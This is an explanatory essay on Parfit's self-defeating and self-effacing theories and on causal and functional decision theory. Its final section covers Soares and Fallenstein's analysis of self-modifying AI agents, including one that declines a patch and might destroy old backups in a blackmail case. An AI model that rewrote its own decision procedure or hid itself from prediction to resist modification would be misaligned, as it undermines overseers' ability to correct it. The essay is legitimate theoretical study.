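# Self-Defeating and Self-Effacing Theories: From Parfit to Self-Modifying Decision Theories

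## How a theory can defeat itself or tell people not to believe it

A theory of rationality or morality is *self-defeating* when following it, or being disposed to follow it, leaves people further from the theory's own aims than they would otherwise be. It is *self-effacing* when it tells everyone to come to believe some other theory. The British philosopher Derek Parfit began *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with these ideas because an argument from self-defeat seems to need no outside premises. If a theory fails by its own standard, critics can reject it without defending a rival standard. He thought that all the best-known theories are self-defeating in some way, and that in some cases this is no objection to them.

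A similar argument later appeared in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) objects to causal decision theory, one of the field's two standard theories, partly on the ground that an agent using it would rewrite itself to stop using it if it could. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of artificial agents. It borrows an example from Parfit but cites other work for the point about rewriting.

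A question in both literatures is whether a theory is bad if it implies that you would do better, by the theory's own measure, not to follow it. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart (2023) says that many philosophers think so, and he thinks they are wrong. He imagines the founders of a utopian commune choosing a plan of life. One member proposes that each person do the best he can, as an individual, for everybody's freedom and flourishing. Another shows that, by those same measures, the group would do far better if everyone followed a different plan. The first member agrees but still says that each of them ought to follow the original plan, which the others find absurd. Fullhart thinks such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. How absurd it is depends a good deal on how the theory defeats itself, and Parfit distinguished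 several ways it can.

### The Self-interest Theory and its aims

Much of Parfit's argument uses one example, the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is for his own life to go as well as possible for him (p. 4). S is a theory of rationality and does not specify what makes a life go well. It might be happiness, the fulfilment of one's desires, or having things, such as knowledge, that are good for people whether or not they want them.

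Every theory of rationality gives people the aim of acting rationally, and every moral theory gives them the aim of acting morally. These are *formal* aims (p. 3). Theories differ in their *substantive* aims, the particular things they direct people to try to achieve. Parfit calls the substantive aims that a theory T gives people "T-given aims" (p. 5).

According to S, it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, and the supremely rational disposition is that of someone who never does so (p. 8). Parfit calls such a person *never self-denying*. He need not be selfish or always thinking of his own good. He may help a friend out of love, so long as he does not believe that helping will leave him worse off (p. 6). Parfit denies that S must tell everyone to be never self-denying. Under S, being rational is only the formal aim, not a substantive one (p. 9). The substantive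 aim is that one's life go well, and if another disposition would serve that aim better, S implies that a person should acquire it.

What it means to "follow" a theory also depends on an older distinction between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness is a standard for which acts are right or rational, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to defend the view that an act is right when no alternative would produce more good. Critics had objected that applying this view to real situations leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020), although acts are right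 because of their consequences, it does not follow that people should spend all their time calculating those consequences in daily life.

S can also be a criterion without being a procedure. A person's life might meet the standard of S quite well even if he never thought about S. But most of Parfit's examples concern something wider than procedures, namely people's desires and dispositions, which he groups together as motives (p. 8).

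### Indirect self-defeat

A theory T is *indirectly individually self-defeating* when, if someone tries to achieve the aims T gives him, those aims are less well achieved on the whole (p. 5). The definition applies to particular people over particular periods, so a theory may be self-defeating for one person but not for another.

Parfit sets aside cases of plain incompetence. A man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may keep misjudging the risk and end up in prison. His acts are bad for him, but that is his fault and not an objection to S. The more interesting case is a person who never does anything that is worse for him than something else he could have done, yet is worse off because he has the disposition of someone who is never self-denying (pp. 5–6).

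Kate, for example, is a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and falls into a period of depression. Kate is a hedonist about self-interest, so she thinks the best life for her is the happiest one. She believes, correctly, that if she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. So when she overworks, she does what she believes is worse for her, which is irrational according to S. But she might reliably stop in time only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her (p. 6). S is therefore indirectly self-defeating in Kate's case, because even with her irrational acts she is better off as she is than she would be if she were never self-denying.

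The example assumes that Kate is psychologically unable to keep the strong desire and also switch it off at six o'clock. If she could, then according to S she should do that. The assumption is plausible for many things people care about. Fullhart gives the more familiar case of friendship and love, which are among the largest contributors to a good life but which a person with purely self-interested motives cannot have.

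A theory T is *indirectly collectively self-defeating* if several people's attempts to achieve their T-given aims cause those aims to be less well achieved (p. 27). Parfit's example is consequentialism, the family of moral theories whose one ultimate moral aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. He calls someone who is always disposed to do what would make the outcome best a "pure do-gooder". If everyone were a pure do-gooder, people would seldom act on the strong desires that produce most happiness, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's own work well. Parfit thinks total happiness would probably be much lower as a result, even if nobody chose a worse act over a better one (pp. 27–28), but he does not try to prove this (p. 29).

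### Direct self-defeat

In direct self-defeat, people's acts make their T-given aims worse achieved, even when they make no mistakes. Someone *successfully follows* T when he does the available act that best achieves his T-given aims (p. 53). T is *directly individually self-defeating* when it is certain that, if someone successfully follows T, his own T-given aims will as a result be worse achieved than if he had not successfully followed it (p. 55).

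S cannot fail in this way. It gives a person the same aim throughout his life, so if his acts together make his life go as well as possible, each must have been the best available to him. The Present-aim Theory, on which each person should do whatever best achieves his current aims, can defeat itself (pp. 92–93). Fullhart shows how, using the philosopher Brian Hedden's version of the Russian nobleman story. At twenty the nobleman is a fervent left-winger, and he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent right-winger. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be free to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age, giving to the cause he then favours is the better choice, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives to both and the gifts cancel out, though at both ages he would rather have given nothing.

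With more than one person the same structure is very common. T is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow T, they thereby leave the T-given aims of each less well achieved than if none of them had (p. 55). The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two people separately about a joint crime, and each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other will do. These are Parfit's figures (p. 57):

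| | B confesses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A confesses** | 10 years each | A goes free, B gets 12 years |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 12 years, B goes free | 2 years each |

Whatever B does, A saves two years by confessing. If B confesses, A serves ten years instead of twelve, and if B stays silent, A serves none instead of two. The same holds for B. Each successfully follows S only if he confesses, but if both confess, they serve ten years each when they could have served two each by staying silent.

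Unlike Kate's case, this one doesn't depend on temperament. If both prisoners confess, both serve ten years, whatever their motives. The case requires a theory that gives different people different aims, a situation in which each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and no way for one person's choice to influence another's (p. 56). Parfit thought that real two-person dilemmas are rare, because people who meet again can reward or punish each other, but dilemmas among large numbers of people are very common. When the sea is overfished, for example, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but all of them do worse if they all try (p. 62).

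The word "certain" in these definitions excludes theories that people can all follow with either a good or a bad result. Fullhart describes two doctors who could save a patient only by operating together. Each knows that the other will stay at home with a child who has flu, so each does best, given what the other will do, by staying at home too, and the patient dies. Under a moral theory that judges each doctor's act by its results, given what the other will actually do, neither acts wrongly. But both would also have followed the theory if both had come in, so it permits the best outcome but doesn't ensure it. Parfit considered a looser definition that would have counted such cases as direct self-defeat, and rejected it (pp. 53–54). Under the stricter definition, consequentialism can never be directly self-defeating, because it gives everyone the same aims, and if people together produce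 the best outcome, none of them could have done better by acting differently. Fullhart prefers to consider the wider class as well, and calls such theories "possibly directly self-defeating".

### Self-effacing theories

A theory is self-effacing when it tells everyone to make himself believe some other theory (p. 24). Parfit describes how S could be self-effacing. Suppose that lie detectors became so cheap and accurate that nobody could deceive anybody (p. 18). People would then exclude anyone who breaks promises for his own benefit from agreements that benefit all parties, so each person would do better if he became trustworthy. Suppose also that nobody could become trustworthy without believing that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for oneself. That belief contradicts S, but holding it would make each person's life go better, so S would tell everyone to acquire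 it.

A theory can be indirectly self-defeating without being self-effacing. Kate, for example, still believes S. She thinks her bouts of overwork are irrational, but also that it would be irrational to rid herself of the desire that causes them. A self-effacing theory also doesn't have to be self-defeating. If everyone followed S by ceasing to believe it, each would be better off, which is the aim of S. Parfit held that such a theory could still be true.

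Parfit says that S might be self-effacing and that consequentialism would at most be partly so, telling some people to believe another theory while a few went on believing consequentialism (pp. 41–42). Readers sometimes attribute stronger claims to him. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, the opening of a volume of essays on Parfit's book, writes at one point that both theories are self-effacing.

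### The hitchhiker in the desert

Kate's story works only for a hedonist. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants could reply that overwork is good for Kate, since it fulfils her strongest desire. So Parfit adds a case that does not depend on hedonism (p. 7).

A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers her a great reward if she will take him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He is also transparent, meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he is never self-denying and that, once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger can see this too, so she drives off and he spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy,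 disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him, she would have driven him home.

Parfit replies to the objection that a never self-denying man could simply decide to keep his promise, since the decision would be good for him by making the stranger believe him. The man knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will no longer be never self-denying when he gets home. Assuming he would believe this only if it were true, the man who gets the ride does not remain never self-denying. Accepting the objection therefore means accepting that it was better for him not to remain so.

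Parfit uses the case to show that a disposition can be bad for the person who has it, not to argue that it would be rational for the man to pay once he is home. Decision theorists do ask whether paying would be rational, usually about a harsher version of the case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she reaches the city?

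The figure of 99% does not settle how the driver's mistakes fall. If she misjudges honest and dishonest agents equally often, the expected results are these:

- An agent who would pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- An agent who would not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

At these stakes, agents who would pay do better on average as long as the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

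### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

An agent who would refuse to pay may be following *causal decision theory* (CDT), the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Utility is a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several ways of making this precise. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent lists the hypotheses K₁, K₂ and so on about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. The expected utility of an act A is then

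EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A).

The probabilities P(Kᵢ) are the same for every act, because the agent's choice has no influence over which hypothesis is true. *Evidential decision theory* instead uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act can rank higher because it is a sign of good results that it does nothing to cause.

Once the agent is in the city, nothing she does can undo the ride. Paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so CDT recommends keeping the money. If she foresees this in the desert, she cannot honestly say that she would pay.

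The best-known test of CDT is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

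| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque one. If *p* is her probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Yet if the predictor is 99% accurate about both kinds of agent, one-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

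Yudkowsky and Soares think results like these count against CDT. They propose replacing it with *functional decision theory* (FDT), on which an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision function wherever anything computes or predicts it. An agent who follows FDT treats a predictor's forecast as depending on her choice, so she takes one box and pays the driver.

Defenders of CDT answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that someone who expects to face the problem would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. In Parfit's terms, this treats CDT as indirectly self-defeating. Two-boxing never costs the agent anything once the boxes are in front of her. The million is missing from the opaque box because, when the predictor studied her,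 she was the sort of agent who would take both.

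## Why Parfit held that a self-effacing theory can still be true

Kate would be worse off if she were never self-denying, and the driver stranded in the desert is worse off because he is never self-denying. Parfit thinks these cases don't show that S fails by its own standard, because the harm comes from having the disposition, not from obeying S. Under S, a person harmed by this disposition should change it if he can. If he can change it but doesn't, he suffers because he has disobeyed S. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. The patient's death is no criticism of the doctor (p. 11).

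Some people may be unable to do what they believe to be irrational. They could change their disposition only by giving up their belief in S, so S would imply that they should give it up if they can. If this were true of everyone, S would be self-effacing. Parfit doesn't think this would make S a failure. S is a theory about what it is rational to do, and it doesn't imply that true beliefs, even about rationality, are always good for people. He says that if we pretend that theories have aims, their aim is to be true, or to be the best theory, rather than to be believed (p. 24). He admits that the truth about rationality would then be "depressingly convoluted", but he thinks we cannot assume that the truth is simple.

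### Making oneself irrational

A theory might pass its own test and still be unacceptable for other reasons. According to S, Kate should keep a desire that will make her act irrationally. Parfit argues that a correct theory of rationality can have this implication, using a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling (pp. 12–13).

A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. Giving in is dangerous because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them describing his getaway car. Ignoring the threat is dangerous too. The man has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and he drinks it. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children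 and so would like them killed. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and he is unlikely to write down a number plate, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit thinks that, on any plausible theory, it was rational to take the drug. So it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and it is no objection to S that it sometimes implies people should do this. The case also refutes a principle he calls G1, that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the man to return to his senses, yet what he does under the drug is irrational. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*.

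Kate can say something similar about her overwork. An objector might reply that a theory cannot demand the impossible, as S does here, since Kate acts irrationally whether she keeps her desire or gets rid of it. But the man with the safe also acts irrationally whether he refuses the drug or takes it, since taking it makes him irrational afterward. If every plausible theory implies this in his case, the implication cannot be a special fault of S (p. 16).

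Unlike the drugged man, who has lost his mind, Kate knows what she is doing and does it voluntarily. G1 is still false, because it is a claim about all motives and a single counterexample refutes it. But the falsity of G1 doesn't show that Kate's overwork is irrational, and someone who rejects S can still say that it was rational.

### Beliefs that it would pay to have

Some philosophers have tried to use the self-effacement of S to prove that it is rational to be moral. In the world of perfect lie detectors, S might imply that everyone should believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. Parfit calls this belief B. These philosophers argue that B is correct because S implies that we should believe it.

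Parfit answers with a dilemma (pp. 19–20). If S is true, B is false, because they contradict each other. If S is false, the fact that S implies that people should believe B is no evidence for B. Either way, the argument does not support B, although there may be other grounds for believing it.

Parfit knew people whom this did not convince, so he also attacked a principle they seemed to rely on. The principle, which he calls G2, says that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. His counterexample involves threats. Someone makes a *threat*, in Parfit's sense, when he says that, unless he gets his way, he will do something that would be worse for both parties. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, and a *threat-ignorer* always ignores other people's threats, even when doing so is worse for him. Among people who cannot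 deceive each other, a threat-fulfiller has great power over anyone who is never self-denying. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, because nobody gains by threatening someone he knows will ignore him.

In My Slavery, two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that could blow up the island. The slave cannot escape by killing him, because the bomb will explode unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can become a threat-ignorer, and Parfit supposes that he can do so only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. There is a small risk that this will go badly, but the slave's life is wretched and the belief will almost certainly free him. S therefore implies that he should acquire the belief, and when he does, his slavery ends.

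By bad luck, the master then forgets for a moment that the former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the former slave has just picked. The former slave knows that the threat is real but now believes that it is rational to ignore it, so he keeps the coconut and they both die. It was rational for him to acquire this belief, but Parfit thinks that acting on it was irrational, since it was disastrous for him and better for no one (p. 22). If Parfit is right, G2 is false.

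Anyone who accepts B must also think that S is false. To use S to support B, they therefore need a further principle, G3: if a false theory about rationality tells people to make themselves hold a belief, this supports the belief. Parfit imagines one false theory that tells people to believe that the Earth is flat, and another that tells them to believe that the Moon is blue (p. 23). Neither piece of advice would be evidence about the Earth or the Moon.

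### Gauthier's defence of acting on a good disposition

These examples are objections to a view held by the philosopher David Gauthier. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain. He also argues that once someone has this disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when a particular act is to that person's disadvantage. Gauthier calls such a person a constrained maximizer.

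Gauthier at first accepted what this implies in the island case, that it is rational to ignore the fatal threat. He later narrowed his view, notably in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994). According to MacIntosh (2022), he argues there that a person should not carry out an intention when he expects that doing so will make his life go worse than if he had never had the intention. This test treats promises and threats differently. A traveller who pays the driver who rescued him is still better off than if he had never intended to pay, whereas someone who harms himself by carrying out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never intended to carry it out.

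Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies to a similarly narrowed view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The man with the coconut no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand it over. Parfit therefore changes the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If he gives up the coconut, he will soon be free. Acquiring the disposition was still good for him on the whole, so the narrowed view implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die. This seems to me a decisive objection to that view, and it also counts against the test in *Assure and Threaten* if passing the test is enough to make an act rational.

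Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be in one's interests at the time of acting. That gives the right answer on the island, but Parfit argues that Gauthier would then lose his defence of morality. Being trustworthy is in a person's interests while an agreement is being negotiated. But when the time comes to keep it, someone who could secretly break his promise would often do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

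The two also disagree about the robbery. Gauthier says that the drugged man's acts are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. So Parfit adds to the case that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that this is rational, but on Gauthier's view it still is, since it results from a state that it is in the man's interests to be in.

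Gauthier has two main arguments for accepting such results. The first is that people would do better if they believed his view. But he also imagines a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and he grants that these beliefs could be false. Parfit concludes that the argument could show at most that Gauthier's view is a useful illusion. The second argument comes from a dispute with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention or disposition. He considers the resulting acts unwelcome side effects, and holds that one can accept a policy despite its side effects without thinking them rational.

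These objections do not rule out every view of this kind. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's view. It grants that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer this version to CDT or CDT to it, and proposes to judge the two by how well they serve the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

### Consequentialism and a hostile power

Parfit defends consequentialism much as he defends S. If a world of pure do-gooders would be worse than a world of people with strong personal attachments, consequentialism implies that people should not become pure do-gooders. A mother, Clare, may then benefit her child when she could have benefited a stranger much more. She acts wrongly according to her own theory, but from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing* (p. 32).

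Consequentialism might also imply that people should believe something else. Perhaps outcomes would be better if people thought that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse when they stole. But Parfit doubts that it would be best if everyone gave up consequentialism. To keep their new beliefs, people would have to forget why they had adopted them. If circumstances changed and the new morality began, for example, to raise the risk of nuclear war, they would see no reason to revise it. It would be safer for a few people to go on believing consequentialism and to keep evidence of what had happened (pp. 41–42).

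Bernard Williams called this sort of arrangement "Government House" consequentialism, because it treats most people like the natives of a colony. Parfit agrees that nobody could welcome it, but that doesn't make a theory false. He is more cautious about whether a moral theory could be wholly self-effacing and still be the best one. It could be, if moral theories can be straightforwardly true. But some philosophers think of morality as something people construct together, and require, as John Rawls did, that everyone could accept a moral theory and acknowledge it publicly. A self-effacing theory fails that requirement. Parfit leaves the question open (p. 43).

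That leaves people who can change neither their beliefs nor their dispositions. Their belief in S or consequentialism has bad effects by the theory's own standard, and advice to change can't help them. Parfit asks us to imagine that Satan makes belief in the best theory, whichever it is, have bad effects in that theory's terms. If the best moral theory forbids deceit and coercion, for example, he makes those who believe it more deceitful and coercive, against their intentions. It would be better if nobody believed the best theory, but it would still be the best theory (pp. 43–44).

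So the bad effects of believing a theory may refute it if they come from people doing what the theory tells them to do, but not if they come from some separate fact, such as Satan's interference. Parfit suggests that inflexible people are like Satan's victims, because S and consequentialism tell them neither to have their dispositions nor to believe these theories (p. 45). One might resist the comparison, since the harm here comes from the ordinary psychological effects of believing the theory, not from anyone's interference. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* raises a different difficulty, which is that consequentialists cannot straightforwardly borrow the decision procedures of people who reject consequentialism.

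### When obeying the theory does the harm

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harm does come from acting as S requires. Parfit nevertheless thinks that this does not refute S. S is universal, in that it applies to everyone, but it is not a collective code. If people were choosing a code to teach in schools, S would imply that they should choose some version of morality. But S is a theory about what it is rational for each individual to do, and each prisoner who confesses does what is best for himself (p. 92).

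Parfit thinks that common-sense morality cannot be defended in this way. Most people believe that they have special obligations to their own children, patients, clients and so on, which gives different people different aims. Suppose that two strangers each have four children in mortal danger and cannot communicate. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. Two children live if both give priority to their own, and six live if neither does (p. 102). So when both parents follow common-sense morality, fewer of each parent's own children survive.

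Parfit says that, on most views, morality answers the question of how we should all act, so a moral theory has to succeed when everyone follows it (p. 106). He therefore proposes a revision under which, in such cases, everyone should ideally do what will better achieve the moral aims of each. He adds that common-sense morality already comes close to this. Under it, if the parents could communicate, they should promise each other that neither would give priority to his own children.

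The revision also covers cases where some people won't cooperate. Suppose the fishermen in the overfished sea are poor and have children to feed. There is some smallest number who, by restricting their catches, would make their own children better off than if no one had. According to Parfit, each should restrict his catch if he believes that at least that many will (pp. 100–101). Parfit does not conclude that parents should be disposed to let their own child die to save three others. That disposition might be incompatible with loving their children, and it is better on the whole that they love them.

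Fullhart thinks that even direct self-defeat is no reason, by itself, to reject a theory. He sets indirect self-defeat aside, allowing that some forms of it may be a reason. He distinguishes two ways of judging the same situation. From the *Act Perspective*, we judge what an agent should do at one point of choice, given what he knows about what will happen at the others. From the *Pattern Perspective*, we compare whole combinations of choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first perspective implies that each prisoner ought to confess, and the second implies that the two ought to stay silent rather than both confess. These judgements are consistent because they compare different sets of options.

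A prisoner still cannot act on both perspectives, and Fullhart thinks that only the Act Perspective should guide him. Fullhart imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship, each wearing a bracelet that can give electric shocks. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes. If everyone takes theirs off and revolts, the regime will fall. If anyone holds back, those who took theirs off will be tortured for years and then executed. They cannot communicate, and each knows that someone will lose his nerve. Together they would do best to revolt, but each of them should keep the bracelet on. Someone who followed the Pattern Perspective would take his off despite knowing that someone else would hold back.

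The Pattern Perspective is still useful for criticizing people. Professor Procrastinate could easily give a student excellent comments on a paper before her job talk, but he knows that if he agrees, he will watch James Bond films instead. A colleague would give the student mediocre comments on time. Fullhart thinks that the professor should decline, and that the student may still blame him for not giving her the comments he could easily have given.

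Fullhart and Parfit therefore agree that the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't refute S. The dictatorship case is weaker evidence against Parfit's view of morality than it may seem. Each person should keep the bracelet on because he expects others to fail, whereas Parfit's basic revision tells people what to do assuming that everyone will try and succeed. The parents' case is harder, because each parent does better for his own children by giving them priority, whatever the other does. Someone who accepts Fullhart's distinction can still think that a moral theory, unlike a theory of individual rationality, must tell the two parents what to do together.

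## Why an agent using causal decision theory would rewrite itself

A hitchhiker who follows CDT would choose to become someone who pays her debts if she could do so before the driver looks at her. People can seldom change how they will choose just by deciding to, but a computer program that can edit its own code might be able to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out what such a program would become if it started with CDT.

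### Before and after the copying

In the main example, an agent knows that someone is about to make an exact copy of it and that it will then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff. The agent has one chance to rewrite itself before the copying and another afterwards.

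| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Rewrite, so as to cooperate |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| 3 | Each of the two may rewrite itself | Do not rewrite |
| 4 | They play the Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, unless the agent rewrote itself at time 1 |

If the agent leaves its code alone at time 1, two CDT agents will meet at time 4. Both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the new code, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. Rewriting itself causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

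Suppose the agent misses this chance. By time 3 the copy already exists, and neither can affect the other by changing its own code. If *p* is the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate, cooperating has an expected value of 2*p* and defecting has an expected value of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Rewriting itself to cooperate would therefore lower the agent's expected value by 1, whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

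The agent has the same preferences at both times, but when it imagines acting differently, it holds more of the world fixed at time 3 than at time 1. At time 1, the copy's code still depends causally on the agent's, so the agent imagines both changing together. At time 3, it holds the copy's behaviour fixed, even though it knows that they will both do the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of imagining alternatives its *optimization target*. A CDT agent's target changes over time, and by its standard at time 1, the agent does better to prevent this change.

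The example also works with an imperfect copy. Against an opponent who is 90% likely to make the same choice, cooperators average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defectors average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide to FDT and related theories, describes an agent who pays twice because of the same drift. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, she might pay $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor had left, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if she unexpectedly got the chance. Her desires have not changed, unlike those of the Russian nobleman, whose two gifts cancelled out because his desires had changed.

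### Son-of-CDT

The procedure that a CDT agent would install in itself has the name *Son-of-CDT*. An agent that rewrites itself at time *t* wants each of its later acts to be the one that was best by the causal counterfactuals of time *t*, that is, by what it could still bring about at that moment. In the notation of Lewis's formula, it considers every policy π, a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation, and installs the one with the highest value of

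EUₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and π).

Here Pₜ gives the agent's probabilities at *t* for the hypotheses about the causal effects of the policy it installs. After installing the policy, the agent follows it without reconsidering what its acts can cause.

Suppose an agent rewrites itself in this way at 7 a.m. and faces Newcomb's problem at 9. According to Arbital, it will take one box if the predictor scanned its brain at 8, and both boxes if the scan was at 6. The agent treats the two cases differently because at 7 it could causally affect only the later scan. This is so even if the predictor is equally accurate in both cases and, when scanning at 6, foresees the rewriting and everything that follows from it. Likewise, the agent will cooperate with a clone made after 7 and defect against one made before.

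Some predictions are made too early for the agent to change them by rewriting itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after the birth, CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

Strictly speaking, the dividing line is causal, and timing only approximates it. If two identical agents in distant places rewrite themselves at the same moment, neither affects the other by doing so, and each will go on treating the other's later choices as independent of its own. The description also assumes that nobody rewards agents for running particular programs. A CDT agent would install FDT if someone offered a large enough prize for running it.

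### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein first describe an ordinary case of blackmail. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market, and a researcher can predict its behavior perfectly from its code. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system will stop it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. A system using CDT pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. But if the system is warned before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends that it rewrite itself to refuse.

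In *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher already has the system's original code. Only then does the system get a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse. The researcher knows about this chance and works out from the original code whether the system will take it. A system that would install the patch is safe, because the researcher foresees the refusal and keeps the virus back. Yet a CDT system declines the patch. It treats the prediction as fixed, because nothing it does now affects the researcher's study of the old code. It then sees two possibilities:

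- The researcher predicts that it will install the patch. There is no virus, and it loses nothing with or without the patch.
- The researcher predicts that it will decline. The virus arrives, and it loses $150 million with the patch and $100 million without.

By this calculation, the patch never helps and may cost $50 million. A system certain of the second possibility would therefore pay almost $50 million to avoid the patch (Soares and Fallenstein use $49 million). It would then pay the blackmailer too, losing a total of $149 million, whereas a system disposed to accept the patch would have lost nothing. A less confident system would pay less to avoid the patch, up to $25 million if it gave the second possibility a probability of one half.

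A CDT system would decline the patch even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the original code, because the system already has no causal control over what someone might later infer from that code.

Soares and Fallenstein use the case to answer the objection that their research on decision theory is unnecessary, since an intelligent system will notice and repair the faults in its own decision procedure. A CDT system would repair many of them. But it judges each repair by its current optimization target, so it settles on Son-of-CDT and resists the further change that would make it an FDT agent. How much this matters in practice depends on who has the old code or already closely resembles the system. A CDT system could reduce the danger by ordinary causal means, such as destroying old backups before anyone read them, but such means would not work on a copy that someone else already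 had.

### How functional decision theory chooses

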